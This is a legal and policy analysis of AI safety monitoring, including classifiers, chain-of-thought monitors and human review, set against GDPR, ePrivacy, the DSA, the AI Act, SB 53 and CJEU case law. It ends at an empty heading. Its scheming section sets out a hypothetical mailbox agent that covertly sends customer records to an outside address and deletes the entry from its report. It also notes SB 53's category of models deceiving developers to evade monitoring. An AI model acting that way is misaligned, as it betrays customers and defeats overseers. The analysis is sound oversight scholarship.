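# AI Safety Monitoring and the Limits Set by Privacy and Fundamental-Rights Law

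## What does AI oversight look at, and which rights limit it?

AI oversight means checking what people type into AI systems in use, what the systems answer, and what they do when they act on someone's behalf. The companies that run the systems do most of this, largely with automated tools. Misuse detection is monitoring meant to find people who use an AI system to cause harm, for example to build a weapon or plan violence. Scheming detection is monitoring meant to find an AI system that secretly pursues aims its developers or users did not give it.

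AI oversight involves reading material that the law often protects. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and political views, and companies connect AI systems to email accounts that contain other people's messages. Fundamental-rights law in Europe, the United States and Canada restricts who may read such material, on what grounds and how much of it. Legislators and judges developed most of these rules for telephone lines, email, bank records and web hosting. Few courts have ruled on the monitoring of AI systems, so lawyers must infer much of how the rules apply from those older settings.

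### The monitoring pipeline

Two hypothetical cases illustrate what monitoring covers. In one, a user asks a chatbot for help making a virus spread more easily between animals. The user could be a vaccine researcher, a novelist or someone who means harm. In the other, a company tells an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with software tools) to sort complaints and draft replies in its customer-service mailbox. Partway through, the agent sends a file of customer records to an outside address that nobody told it to use.

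Monitoring usually starts with a classifier, an automated program that sorts content into categories such as dangerous and harmless. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, classifiers analyse what users type and check the model's responses before or after delivery. A classifier has to process every message to find the few that matter, so it checks other users' recipes and love letters as well as the pathogen user's question. Lawyers call this general monitoring, which means checking all, or nearly all, of what a service's users send or store, without prior suspicion of anyone.

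Oversight of the mailbox agent looks instead at the chain of thought, which is the written reasoning a model produces before it answers or acts, and the agent log, which records the agent's steps, tool calls and data accesses. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for software developers, describes a monitor that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions when the agent handles sensitive data or makes destructive changes. A log of work in a mailbox can contain passages from the mail, so the monitor may also process the words of customers who have never used the AI system and do not know it exists.

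If the classifier finds something suspicious, it raises a flag, which can have effects before any person sees it. OpenAI says in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that its filters block the answer to a biology request that looks unsafe and trigger an automated review. The agent monitor works alongside the agent with a delay, so the agent may have already sent the customer file out before the monitor stops it. OpenAI also warns developers that a flag does not establish that the user broke a rule or that the agent disobeyed. The flag still creates a new record that links an account to a suspicion.

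Many such suspicions will be wrong. When real dangers are rare, false positives (harmless items that a classifier wrongly flags) far outnumber them. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 conversations in 100 million come from people seriously planning a biological attack. A classifier that flags nine of those 10, and wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a thousand, would produce about 100,000 false flags and nine true ones.

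Human reviewers are meant to sort these out, and to do so they read more than the flagged exchange. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), trained staff also look at the surrounding conversation and patterns of behaviour over time, because a message that seems harmless alone may look different in a series. In the case of the pathogen user, a stranger may read earlier chats to find out whether the user has a laboratory job. For the mailbox agent, a reviewer must compare what the agent did with what the company asked it to do, which requires reading the instructions, the log and perhaps the letters.

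If the reviewer finds a violation, the company warns or bans the user. This step uses account data, including anything that helps the company recognise the same person behind a new account. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* lists 11.4 million banned accounts between January and June 2026, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 overturned bans, a little over a tenth of the appeals. The bans cover every kind of violation, including use from countries that Anthropic does not serve, so the figures indicate the scale of enforcement but not the error rate of any classifier. In the mailbox case, there may be no user to punish. The company cuts off the agent's access, and the developer tries to correct the model.

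A small share of cases goes to the authorities. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. If a company reported the pathogen user, its notes could start a criminal investigation. The mailbox agent's mistake would more likely be reported to a data protection regulator. According to the law-firm guide in Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026* (2026), the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy statute, requires a company that learns of a data breach likely to put people's rights at risk to notify the regulator, within 72 hours where feasible.

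Storage runs alongside every other step of monitoring, though most descriptions put it last. Reviewers need stored conversations to see patterns that build up over weeks, but police can demand the archive and thieves can steal it. Some business customers therefore buy zero data retention, which means the provider does not store their prompts and outputs after answering. This weakens oversight. For example, OpenAI tells these customers that they may receive a safety alert without a stated reason.

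Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a case that involved most of these steps. In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would have altered the chikungunya virus, which mosquitoes carry, to change how it spreads and escapes immunity. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military institute, which led Anthropic to investigate further. It found a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Claude is unavailable, and that used a zero-data-retention service to hide content. Anthropic banned the accounts and shared its findings with other AI companies and with governments, but the operator returned within days. Anthropic does not assert that the scientists intended harm, since the same research could help develop vaccines or weapons.

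### How scheming detection differs from misuse detection

Misuse detection treats the user as the possible source of danger, while scheming detection monitors the AI system, whose victim may well be the user. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) defines scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, so conduct must be both covert and misaligned to count. The mailbox agent schemed if it sent the file for some purpose of its own and then removed the entry from its report, but not if it misread its instructions and openly sent the file to the wrong address by mistake.

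An AI system has no privacy rights in European, US or Canadian law, but detecting scheming can still raise legal problems because the evidence is mixed with human data. Developers could avoid this by testing models only in laboratories. However, Shaffer Shane and colleagues point out that a model may behave differently once it recognises a test, that many test scenarios are artificial, and that experiments cannot show how often scheming happens in ordinary use. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, argues on OpenAI's behalf that some failures appear only after release. Her method uses reasoning models to look for these failures in real interactions, using users' responses as clues, so it involves reading what people wrote to the model.

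AI oversight can also cover many people. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company monitors for misalignment wherever outside customers use its GPT-6 Astra model with tools, so a customer doesn't have to be under suspicion to be monitored.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues used a less intrusive source, conversations that users had themselves posted on X. After removing usernames, they examined 183,420 transcripts and identified 698 incidents of scheming or related behaviour between October 2025 and March 2026. The method avoids private conversations, but it misses anything that users did not notice or chose not to post, which is a serious gap when the behaviour is covert.

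### The rules and rights that limit monitoring

Article 8 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms and hosts, forbids authorities to impose a general obligation on intermediary services to monitor what they transmit or store, or to actively look for signs of illegal activity. It does not stop a company from monitoring by choice. Intermediary services transmit or store information supplied by their users. A chatbot does not fit this definition neatly, because the model writes half of the conversation. Anthropic treats certain features of Claude.ai as falling under the Act.

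Data protection law applies regardless of who wants the monitoring. It covers personal data, meaning information relating to an identified or identifiable person, which includes both the pathogen user's account and the names in the mailbox. According to Chambers, a company needs one of six legal grounds to process such data under the GDPR, including consent, a legal obligation and the company's own legitimate interests. Under the data minimisation rule, it may process only the data necessary for a stated purpose. Stricter conditions apply to information on health, religion, political opinions or sex life, all common subjects of chatbot conversations. The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions with serious effects on a person, which could matter for automatic bans.

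Secrecy of communications is an older protection that began with sealed letters and telephone calls. Article 5(1) of the EU's ePrivacy Directive requires member states to prohibit anyone other than the users from listening to, storing or otherwise intercepting communications without the users' consent, unless a law authorises it. The US counterpart, the Electronic Communications Privacy Act, has exceptions for consent, ordinary business activity and emergencies (de Mello Barreto, 2025, *Balancing Safety and Privacy*). It is debatable whether a message to a machine counts as a communication under these laws. Messages in a mailbox more clearly qualify, at least while they are in transit.

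Constitutional rights underlie these statutes. The Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union (the EU Charter) protects private life and communications in Article 7, personal data in Article 8, and freedom of expression and information in Article 11. Article 11 is relevant to monitoring because people may stop asking an AI system questions if they expect someone else to read them. EU courts check whether EU laws, and national laws that apply EU law, comply with the EU Charter.

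Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private and family life, home and correspondence. The Convention is a separate treaty from the EU Charter, with its own court in Strasbourg, and also binds countries outside the EU, such as the United Kingdom. According to *Title VII General Provisions*, from the EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA), Charter rights that correspond to Convention rights have the same meaning and scope.

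The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches and seizures by the government. US courts ask whether the government intruded on a reasonable expectation of privacy. They have traditionally held that people have no such expectation for information they voluntarily give to a company, though de Mello Barreto describes newer rulings that give digital data more protection.

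Section 8 of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms guarantees security against unreasonable search or seizure. It also restrains the state and depends on whether a person has a reasonable expectation of privacy.

### The proportionality test

Hardly any of these rights is absolute. In Europe, the proportionality test decides whether a limit on them is lawful. Its basis in EU law is Article 52(1) of the Charter, which FRA's *Article 52* reproduces in full. Take an imaginary statute that orders every AI provider to scan all conversations for requests about pathogens. A court would work through roughly these steps:

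1. The limit needs a basis in law. A statute that defines what providers must look for, and who sees the results, can supply one. A minister's telephone call to a provider cannot.
2. The limit must respect the essence of the right, the core that no aim can override. *Concept of essence of fundamental rights in the EU legal order*, a study of this idea, records the description of such a breach as an "extreme infringement". A measure that goes this far fails without any weighing of its benefits.
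3. It must pursue a legitimate aim. Preventing a man-made epidemic plainly is one.
4. It must work, in the sense of contributing to that aim. Scanning need not catch every attacker, but a government should be able to show that it catches some.
5. It must go no further than necessary. Judges would ask about milder measures that protect nearly as well, such as training models to refuse, or reserving the most capable biology functions for vetted researchers.
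6. It must cost less than it gains. Here the 100,000 wrongly flagged conversations go on the scale against the nine real ones, and against the number of lives that those nine might threaten.

The European Court of Human Rights asks similar questions under Article 8 of the Convention, and Canadian courts ask their own version of them about laws that limit Charter rights. US judges instead ask whether the government conducted a search and, if so, whether it was reasonable, which often depends on whether the police had a warrant.

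### Who wants the monitoring

The same classifier can be lawful or unlawful depending on who prompted its use. Monitoring is voluntary when a company chooses it freely, for instance to enforce its own terms of use, and mandated when the law requires it. Induced monitoring falls between the two. The state rewards it or presses for it without formally ordering it, for example by protecting providers from lawsuits if they scan or by hinting at stricter regulation if they don't.

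Constitutional rights mainly bind the state, so the Fourth Amendment does not apply if a provider scans the pathogen user's chats on its own initiative. In Europe, the provider must still comply with data protection law and any applicable rule on the secrecy of communications. If the state orders the scan, constitutional rights apply directly, and so does the ban on general monitoring if the provider is an intermediary service in the EU.

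Induced monitoring is the hardest to classify. In the United States, as de Mello Barreto explains, enough government encouragement or participation can turn a private search into a state one, but officials can press a company without leaving much trace. He cites Mark Zuckerberg's regret at yielding to government pressure over Meta's removal of posts during the COVID-19 pandemic. The content of a legal duty also matters. US law requires online services to report child sexual abuse material that they find, but does not require them to look for it, and appeals courts have upheld the arrangement because it leaves that choice to the companies. The drawback, according to de Mello Barreto, is that a duty to report whatever they find gives companies a motive to look less.

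### The case for monitoring and the case against

The European Convention on Human Rights requires governments to protect life as well as privacy. In *Osman v United Kingdom* (1998), the European Court of Human Rights held that, under the Article 2 right to life, authorities must take reasonable steps when they know, or ought to know, of a real and immediate risk to an identified person from someone else's crime. Because this duty concerns a particular danger, it supports passing on a credible threat more strongly than it supports searching everyone's conversations for threats that nobody yet suspects. States must also maintain laws and police forces that deter killing, and a government could cite that duty to justify a broader monitoring law. The US Constitution, by contrast, generally does not require the state to protect people from private violence.

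Anthropic argues that AI providers see signs of dangerous work that governments and international bodies don't. A provider that ignores these signs may be discarding the only early warning. Because a user banned from one service can move to another, de Mello Barreto sees a need for central reporting through which developers can warn each other.

But De Mello Barreto, who favours carefully designed oversight, concedes that conversations with AI can expose intimate thoughts in a way that bank records do not. Searches also turn up mostly innocent activity, even when there are good grounds for suspicion. When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity associated with institutions of adversarial states, it found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun also questions the companies' authority. In WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked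 misuse of its AI* (2026), an Associated Press story, he objects that AI companies have to make "value judgments at societal scale without any kind of democratic or deliberative oversight".

Much of the disagreement over monitoring is about how to interpret evasion. The people behind the chikungunya platform disguised their location, hid their content and returned after the ban, while ordinary users did none of this and remained fully visible. A civil-liberties lawyer can therefore argue that scanning burdens mainly the innocent. Anthropic instead concludes that safe access to advanced biology requires identity checks and some data retention, and that classifiers alone cannot distinguish good from bad intent in such technical work. It proposes to offer the most advanced biological capabilities only through programmes for trusted users. Such a programme could reduce the need to read everyone's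 conversations, but scientists would have to give up their anonymity to join it.

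## What monitoring happens now, and what does AI law ask for?

The large AI companies already scan conversations and keep some of them for years, under rules they wrote themselves. The EU and California now regulate these companies. The legal limits on scanning depend partly on whether the new laws require it or leave the choice to the companies.

### What the companies scan and who may read it

OpenAI's API lets other companies build its models into their own products. By default, OpenAI creates abuse-monitoring logs for all API use, which can contain prompts, responses and the outputs of classifiers run on them. It also checks for child sexual abuse material in the images and files that customers submit. If the scan detects a likely case, OpenAI keeps the image for a person to review, even if the customer has zero data retention.

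OpenAI says authorised staff and outside contractors may access users' content on ChatGPT and its other consumer services to investigate abuse or a security incident, provide support, handle legal matters, or improve its models. Users can opt out of access for model improvement, but not for abuse investigations.

Google makes a similar distinction. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), human reviewers, some of them contractors, read a subset of chats with its Gemini assistant to judge answer quality and deal with violations of its terms. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to contractors. Turning off the "Keep Activity" setting stops reviews meant to improve Google's products, but reviewers may still read the user's chats to protect Google, its users and the public.

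Anthropic's automated systems flag conversations that appear to violate its usage policy. Its retention notices do not specify who may read the flagged conversations. In an October 2025 version of its training policy, Anthropic reserved the right to use them to train models for its safety team. This right is separate from the permission it asks users for in ordinary training.

Employers may also be able to read what people write to a chatbot at work. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Enterprise Privacy*, an automated record of policy changes, describes a May 2026 revision under which a customer's administrators can view, export and delete any conversation in their workspace.

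### How long the companies keep conversations

OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* both allow up to 30 days for a deleted chat to be removed from the company's systems, with exceptions for safety and legal reasons. Business customers have separate terms. Under Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, for example, the company normally deletes API traffic automatically within 30 days.

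| Company | Ordinary consumer chats | Business accounts | Flagged or reviewed chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days; temporary chats up to 30 days | API logs up to 30 days; in ChatGPT Enterprise, the customer's administrators set the period | No fixed maximum; longer than 30 days where security or legal reasons require it |
| Anthropic | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days; up to 5 years in de-identified form if the user allows training | API traffic up to 30 days; saved chats until deletion, then up to 30 days | Text up to 2 years and classifier scores up to 7 years, for consumers and businesses alike |
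| Google | 18 months by default, or 3 months, 36 months or no limit if the user chooses; 72 hours for temporary chats or with Keep Activity off | Work and school accounts may have different terms | Up to 3 years after human review, even if the user deletes the chat |

Anthropic's longer retention periods depend on its classifier. An automated flag is enough for the company to keep a conversation for up to two years, even if no person confirms the suspicion. In the invented example of 100 million conversations, the company could keep about 100,000 harmless ones for that long. It can also keep the classifier's score five years longer than the text, and without the text, a user or regulator would find it hard to check whether the classifier was right.

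OpenAI's exception for legal reasons has already affected ordinary users. In 2025, a US court hearing *The New York Times*'s copyright lawsuit ordered the company to preserve chats that users had deleted. Google detaches reviewed chats from accounts, which partly protects users' identities, though a chat may still contain names. Detaching the chats also prevents users from finding and deleting the copies.

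Short retention periods, such as the 72 hours for temporary Gemini chats, make it harder to spot misuse that builds up over weeks. OpenAI addresses this on its API by reserving the right to suspend zero data retention for particular customers and models when it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks.

### What the EU AI Act requires of the most capable models

Article 55 of the AI Act, the EU's main statute on artificial intelligence, sets duties for providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. These models can do many kinds of tasks and are capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The experts who led the drafting of the Act's code of practice on these models wrote in a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page that they expected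 about 5 to 15 providers to have these duties. They warn that the threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years.

Article 55 requires these providers to:

- evaluate the model, including by attacking it as an adversary would
- assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that arise from the model's use
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator
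- protect the model and its infrastructure against hacking and theft

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed other parts of the Act but not these duties.

A provider can hardly assess the risks of a model's use without knowing anything about how people use it, but Article 55 does not specify how the provider should find out, and it does not mention prompts, chats or user accounts.

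### What the Code of Practice adds

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) offers one way to comply with Article 55. Its safety chapter turns the article into detailed commitments for companies that sign. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all signed in 2025.

Measure 3.5 commits them to "appropriate" post-market monitoring, which means gathering information about a model after its release. A company that runs its own chatbot has to monitor the model's behaviour there too. The measure lists 11 example methods, most of which do not involve private conversations. They include collecting user feedback, paying people who find flaws, and searching public forums and known malware for patterns of use.

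Two of the examples are closer to the monitoring pipeline. One is privacy-preserving logging and metadata analysis of the model's inputs and outputs, which could help detect misuse. The other is monitoring aspects of a model that outsiders cannot see, such as hidden chains of thought, which is more useful for detecting scheming. Hidden reasoning can also contain personal data, for example when a model repeats the details of someone's medical question.

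Under Measure 5.1, safety mitigations must be robust enough to withstand deliberate attempts to get around them. Monitoring and filtering inputs and outputs is one of eight examples. Others include removing dangerous material from training data, training the model to refuse certain requests, and giving access only to vetted users.

These methods are examples, so a company does not break the Code merely by leaving one out. Measure 3.5 requires it to take the listed methods into account, and both measures require what it does to be appropriate to the risk. A company could, for instance, rely more on vetted access and less on scanning.

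The Code is also voluntary, so a company cannot tell a data protection regulator that the Code forced it to scan. A provider that does not sign must still comply with Article 55, but it can use other adequate means to show the AI Office that it does. Samwald and colleagues state that even adherence to the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, and the recitals of the Omnibus (the explanatory paragraphs before its articles) confirm that codes of practice create no presumption of conformity.

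In practice, companies may have less choice than the word "examples" suggests. Samwald and colleagues write that appropriate measures will often mean at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method conclusively rules out the risk. Companies must also describe their mitigations to the AI Office, including how these meet Measure 5.1 and where they fall short. If all the leading developers filter inputs and outputs, a company that only trains its model to refuse would have to show that the model resists jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat such training). That would be difficult, and the resulting pressure to filter would look like induced monitoring.

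The Code also supports the opposite argument, because its recitals call for proportionate measures and recognise alternatives that achieve equal or better safety more efficiently. Its logging example specifies privacy-preserving techniques. The Code also puts more pressure on companies to use filters than to store conversations or have people review them, since a filter can block a dangerous answer without keeping the conversation. Its best argument for storage is the recital on serious incidents, which warns that companies may lose or overwrite relevant information before they learn of an incident. This justifies keeping some records in advance, but it does not show that a company needs to keep every conversation.

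### Logs for high-risk systems

A separate part of the AI Act covers high-risk systems. These include AI used for sensitive purposes listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, and AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products under Annex I, such as medical devices. A general chatbot or an agent that sorts customer complaints is not normally high-risk, but the agent probably would be if a company used it to rank job applicants.

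Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Under Article 19, providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26 places a similar duty on deployers, the organisations that use the systems, and requires them to monitor how the systems operate. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform after release, in proportion to the risks.

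Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires event logs, which need not be full transcripts. It prescribes minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. For other systems, the logs must help to trace risks and support monitoring. A hiring system might do this by recording the time, software version, score and any human correction, without keeping a second copy of the applicant's letter. A provider that suspected an agent of scheming would probably need more detail, including the agent's tool calls and the data it opened.

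The Omnibus postponed Articles 12, 19 and 26 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. The European Union said the delay was needed because technical standards were late and national authorities were not yet in place.

The start date for Article 72 is less clear because the article is outside the postponed part of the Act. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, lists it as applicable since 2 August 2026 to providers of certain Annex I systems, but the rules that define a high-risk system are among those postponed. The amended Act also exempts most high-risk systems that reach the market before the new dates, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans. Article 72 will therefore probably have little practical effect before December 2027, although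 no court has ruled on the question.

### The new ban on intimate images

The Omnibus also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026. A provider breaches it by designing a system for that purpose. A provider also breaches it if such content is a foreseeable and reproducible result of its system and it lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent that content and to correct observed or reported misuse.

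This is the closest the AI Act comes to requiring misuse detection. The recitals mention refusal training, prompt guardrails, content classifiers and abuse detection as possible safeguards. They add that providers that keep control of a system, for instance through a website, could follow up on misuse and report it "in full compliance with Union privacy and data protection law". These safeguards are again optional, but the provider of a public image generator would probably struggle to meet the standard without checking outputs automatically. This rule gives the provider of a text-only chatbot much less reason to scan.

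### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, generally within 15 days. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

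Companies are expected to report some cases of scheming under SB 53, but the law does not prescribe how to look for them or require companies to scan users' conversations. It gives companies more freedom than the EU does to choose their own safeguards. However, a developer that promises in its framework to run classifiers on all conversations can face a penalty for not doing so, although it may amend the framework. The state can therefore partly enforce a voluntary practice, which could matter if a user later argues that the scanning is a government search.

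### Does any of these laws order a provider to read every conversation?

None of these laws requires providers to check everything. They set goals, such as acceptable risk, traceable systems and prompt incident reports, and let providers choose how to meet them. It is harder to say whether a provider can meet those goals without checking everything.

How much traffic a provider has to check depends on what it is looking for. Suppose again that 10 conversations in 100 million come from people planning a biological attack. A random sample of one million would contain 0.1 such conversations on average, so a provider that wants to catch individual attackers has to check nearly all traffic. Measuring how a model behaves requires checking much less. If a model schemed in one conversation in 10,000, a sample of 100,000 would contain about ten cases, provided that the monitor could recognise them.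 Measure 3.5 is about gathering information to judge whether a model's risks are acceptable, and sampling can often provide that information. But filtering under Measure 5.1 protects only against requests that pass through the filter.

The duty to reduce misuse creates the strongest legal pressure towards general monitoring, specifically towards running automated filters. The companies themselves decided to have people read ordinary chats and to keep flagged ones for two years, and neither the AI Act nor SB 53 requires either practice.

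A company that handles personal data to meet its duties under the AI Act must still follow EU rules on data protection, privacy and confidential communications under Article 2(7), which the European Union reworded in the Omnibus. The Act leaves the GDPR and the ePrivacy Directive unaffected, apart from narrow exceptions such as one for correcting bias. If a method of monitoring would violate those laws, the provider has to meet its safety duties in another way.

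The AI Office could still narrow the choice through individual decisions. Under the Omnibus, it can order a company that builds both a model and the product based on it, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, to keep data needed to check compliance with the AI Act. It might also find that a provider failed to reduce systemic risk because it did not filter prompts. A challenge to the Act as a disguised order for general monitoring would be stronger against such a decision than against the text of Article 55.

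## Can a European government order an AI provider to monitor everyone?

The AI Act leaves the choice of monitoring methods largely to the companies, so a government that wanted providers to check every conversation would have to order it separately. EU law has prohibited such orders for internet services since the early 2000s. The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, has applied the prohibition to an internet provider and a social network, but it has never had to decide whether AI providers can rely on it. Lawyers disagree about whether a chatbot is a service the prohibition protects.

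### The ban and the room for voluntary checks

The ban on ordering intermediary services to do general monitoring goes back to Article 15 of the E-Commerce Directive, which the EU adopted in 2000. The Directive also protected these services from liability. A host, meaning a service that stores content for its users, was not liable for illegal material it did not know about, if it removed the material quickly once it found out. The ban supported this protection, because a host that had to look at everything could hardly claim not to know what it stored.

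The Digital Services Act (DSA) took over both rules in 2022. The Directive's ban bound only member states, but Article 8 of the DSA rules out a general monitoring obligation whoever imposes it, which would include the European Commission (Council of the European Union, 2022). Recital 30 adds that providers should be under no such obligation "neither de jure, nor de facto". An authority therefore cannot avoid the ban by issuing an order that doesn't mention monitoring but that providers could obey only through general monitoring.

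Specific orders remain lawful. Article 9 covers orders to act against particular items of illegal content. Such an order must include the reasons the content is illegal and information that helps the provider find it, such as a web address. Article 10 covers orders for information about particular users, limited to what the provider has already collected to run its service. If national law allows it, the police could use an Article 10 order to obtain a suspect's stored chats, but not to make the provider start logging everyone else's.

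Under Article 7 of the DSA, companies do not lose their exemption from liability solely because they choose to look for illegal content, provided that they do so in good faith and diligently. According to recital 26, this means acting proportionately and without discrimination, and using automated tools reliable enough to keep errors to a minimum. But if a reviewer finds illegal content, the host knows about it and must remove it promptly or risk liability. Article 7 also does not authorize the search under privacy law, because the DSA leaves the GDPR and the ePrivacy Directive unaffected.

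### Why the Court rejected two copyright filters

The leading case on the ban is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Scarlet Extended SA v Société belge des auteurs, compositeurs et éditeurs SCRL* (2011). SABAM, a Belgian company that manages music rights, complained that customers of the internet provider Scarlet were sharing SABAM's catalogue over peer-to-peer networks, which pass files directly between users' computers. A Brussels court ordered Scarlet to make this impossible. Scarlet appealed, arguing that to comply it would have to watch all the traffic on its network.

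The Court of Justice found that the proposed filter would require Scarlet to pick out the peer-to-peer files from all its customers' communications, find those that contained works in the catalogue, decide which of them people were sharing unlawfully, and block them. The Court held that this meant actively observing all communications of all customers, and was therefore general monitoring.

The Court also found that the order was incompatible with the EU Charter. The filter had no time limit, covered works not yet created, and would run at Scarlet's expense, which seriously infringed the company's freedom to conduct a business. It would also analyse all content systematically and collect the internet addresses of users who sent unlawful files. It might block lawful files too, because the legality of a transmission depended partly on copyright exceptions that differ between member states.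 This reasoning could help an AI provider that falls outside the ban, since the Charter also protects companies that are not intermediary services. However, the Court was weighing these rights against copyright, and preventing a biological attack would weigh far more.

Three months later, the Court reached the same result in *Belgische Vereniging van Auteurs, Componisten en Uitgevers CVBA (SABAM) v Netlog NV* (2012). Netlog ran a social network where tens of millions of people kept profiles, and SABAM wanted it to stop users from sharing music and videos without permission. Unlike Scarlet, Netlog stored its users' information, which made it a host. The filter would have covered almost all of that information, and the Court still classified it as general monitoring. A government therefore could not make a scanning order lawful by exempting a small share of conversations. An AI provider that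 stores past chats resembles Netlog more than Scarlet, although Netlog's profiles were public and chats are private.

### What a provider may be told to find

The Court allowed a broad search in a 2019 case. A Facebook user had insulted Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek, an Austrian Green politician, and Facebook refused to delete the comment. According to the law firm RPC's *Obligations to remove content*, a Vienna court ordered the company in 2016 to remove the post and to stop the spread of her photograph alongside identical or equivalent text. The appeal court required Facebook to act on equivalent text only after being notified of it.

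The case note *Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook on the Expanding Scope of Internet Service Providers’ Monitoring* (2019) explains that, under the ruling, a national court may order a host to remove content identical to something already declared unlawful. The court may extend the order to equivalent content if the message remains essentially the same and the differences in wording do not require the host to make an "independent assessment". The order can apply worldwide, within the limits of international law.

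Facebook could hardly find copies of a comment without comparing it with other people's posts. So the amount of material a company has to check cannot be the whole test, despite the emphasis on "all" customers in *Scarlet Extended*. It matters at least as much whether the order describes its target precisely enough for the company to find matches without judging the content itself.

Stanford CIS (2019), a law and technology centre, points out that the Court interpreted only the E-Commerce Directive and did not say when such a filter would be proportionate under the EU Charter. It adds that the Court's condition seems to prevent courts from requiring employees to review and correct the filter's decisions, since that would call for human judgement. This would be a problem for AI monitoring, where human review is the main remedy for false positives.

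In *Republic of Poland v European Parliament and Council of the European Union* (2022), the Court turned to the rights of users. The EU's 2019 copyright directive had made video and file-sharing platforms directly liable for what their users upload, unless the platforms make their best efforts to keep out works that rightholders have identified. Poland argued that this forced platforms to filter everything and violated freedom of expression. The Court agreed that platforms would in practice have to filter, and attributed the resulting limit on expression to the EU legislature, but it upheld the directive because of its safeguards.

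These safeguards include a ban on blocking lawful uploads, a right for users to quote and parody, and a right to complain and go to court when an upload is wrongly removed. Rightholders must first supply the relevant information, and platforms do not have to block content if they would need to make an independent assessment to establish that it is unlawful. The Court's press release, *Poland v Parliament and Council* (2022), reiterates that a filter that might not adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful content would be incompatible with freedom of expression.

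Applied to AI providers, these rulings suggest the following distinctions. No court has yet ruled on orders like these.

| Hypothetical order | Judgement required of the provider | Likely classification |
|---|---|---|
| Find copies of a bomb-making manual that a court has declared illegal | Almost none, if the order specifies the text | Specific |
| Compare uploaded images with a list of known child abuse images | Almost none | Probably specific |
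| Check the future chats of one suspect | Considerable, but for one account only | Specific |
| Flag anyone who seems to want help with a weapon | An assessment of meaning and intent in every conversation | General |

The orders most likely to count as specific would be of limited use against weapons development, because a user can ask for the same help in many ways and most of the questions would be new to the provider. A government could instead order the provider to search for something more technical, such as listed genetic sequences from dangerous viruses. A program can match sequences without assessing what the user means, but the sequences are not illegal in themselves, and vaccine researchers use them too. The provider would still need to judge who was asking and why before it could identify a threat.

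### Russmedia and checks that data protection law requires

In December 2025, the Court accepted a much more open-ended search. Someone had posted an advertisement on Russmedia's Romanian online marketplace that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her photographs and telephone number. Russmedia removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other websites had already copied it. The law firm Linklaters reports that a Romanian court awarded her €7,000, and that a higher court reversed the award because Russmedia was a host.

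The judgment in *X v Russmedia Digital SRL and Inform Media Press SRL* (2025), which FRA reproduces in part, holds that the marketplace is a controller under the GDPR, meaning that it shares responsibility for the personal data in the advertisements. Before publication, it must identify advertisements that contain sensitive data, such as claims about someone's sex life, and check whether the advertiser is the person the data is about. If not, it must refuse the advertisement unless that person has explicitly consented or another exception applies. The marketplace cannot rely on the E-Commerce Directive's liability exemption or its ban on general monitoring to avoid these duties.

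A marketplace probably cannot find sensitive advertisements without checking all of them. Woods (2025), in *Image Rights and False Claims, Data Protection and Intermediary Immunity*, notes that the Court said such checks could not be classified as general monitoring but did not explain why. She contrasts them with the more closed task of comparing files against a database of known abuse images. A commentary in Tech Policy Press objects that platforms can find the worst content only by monitoring a much larger body of uploads, and that they may then lose their immunity on other claims because of what human reviewers learn.

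*Russmedia* differs in several ways from an order to monitor all chatbot users, though a government could cite it as proof that the Court tolerates broad searches for a good cause. The ruling depended on a clause that excluded data protection from the scope of the E-Commerce Directive, and a law against weapons development has no such exemption. The duty also concerned material that Russmedia was about to publish and had broad contractual rights to exploit, whereas a chatbot does not normally publish its users' prompts. Woods adds that the DSA's wording on its relationship with the GDPR differs from the Directive's, so it is uncertain whether the Court would reason the same way under Article 8.

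### Is a chatbot an intermediary service?

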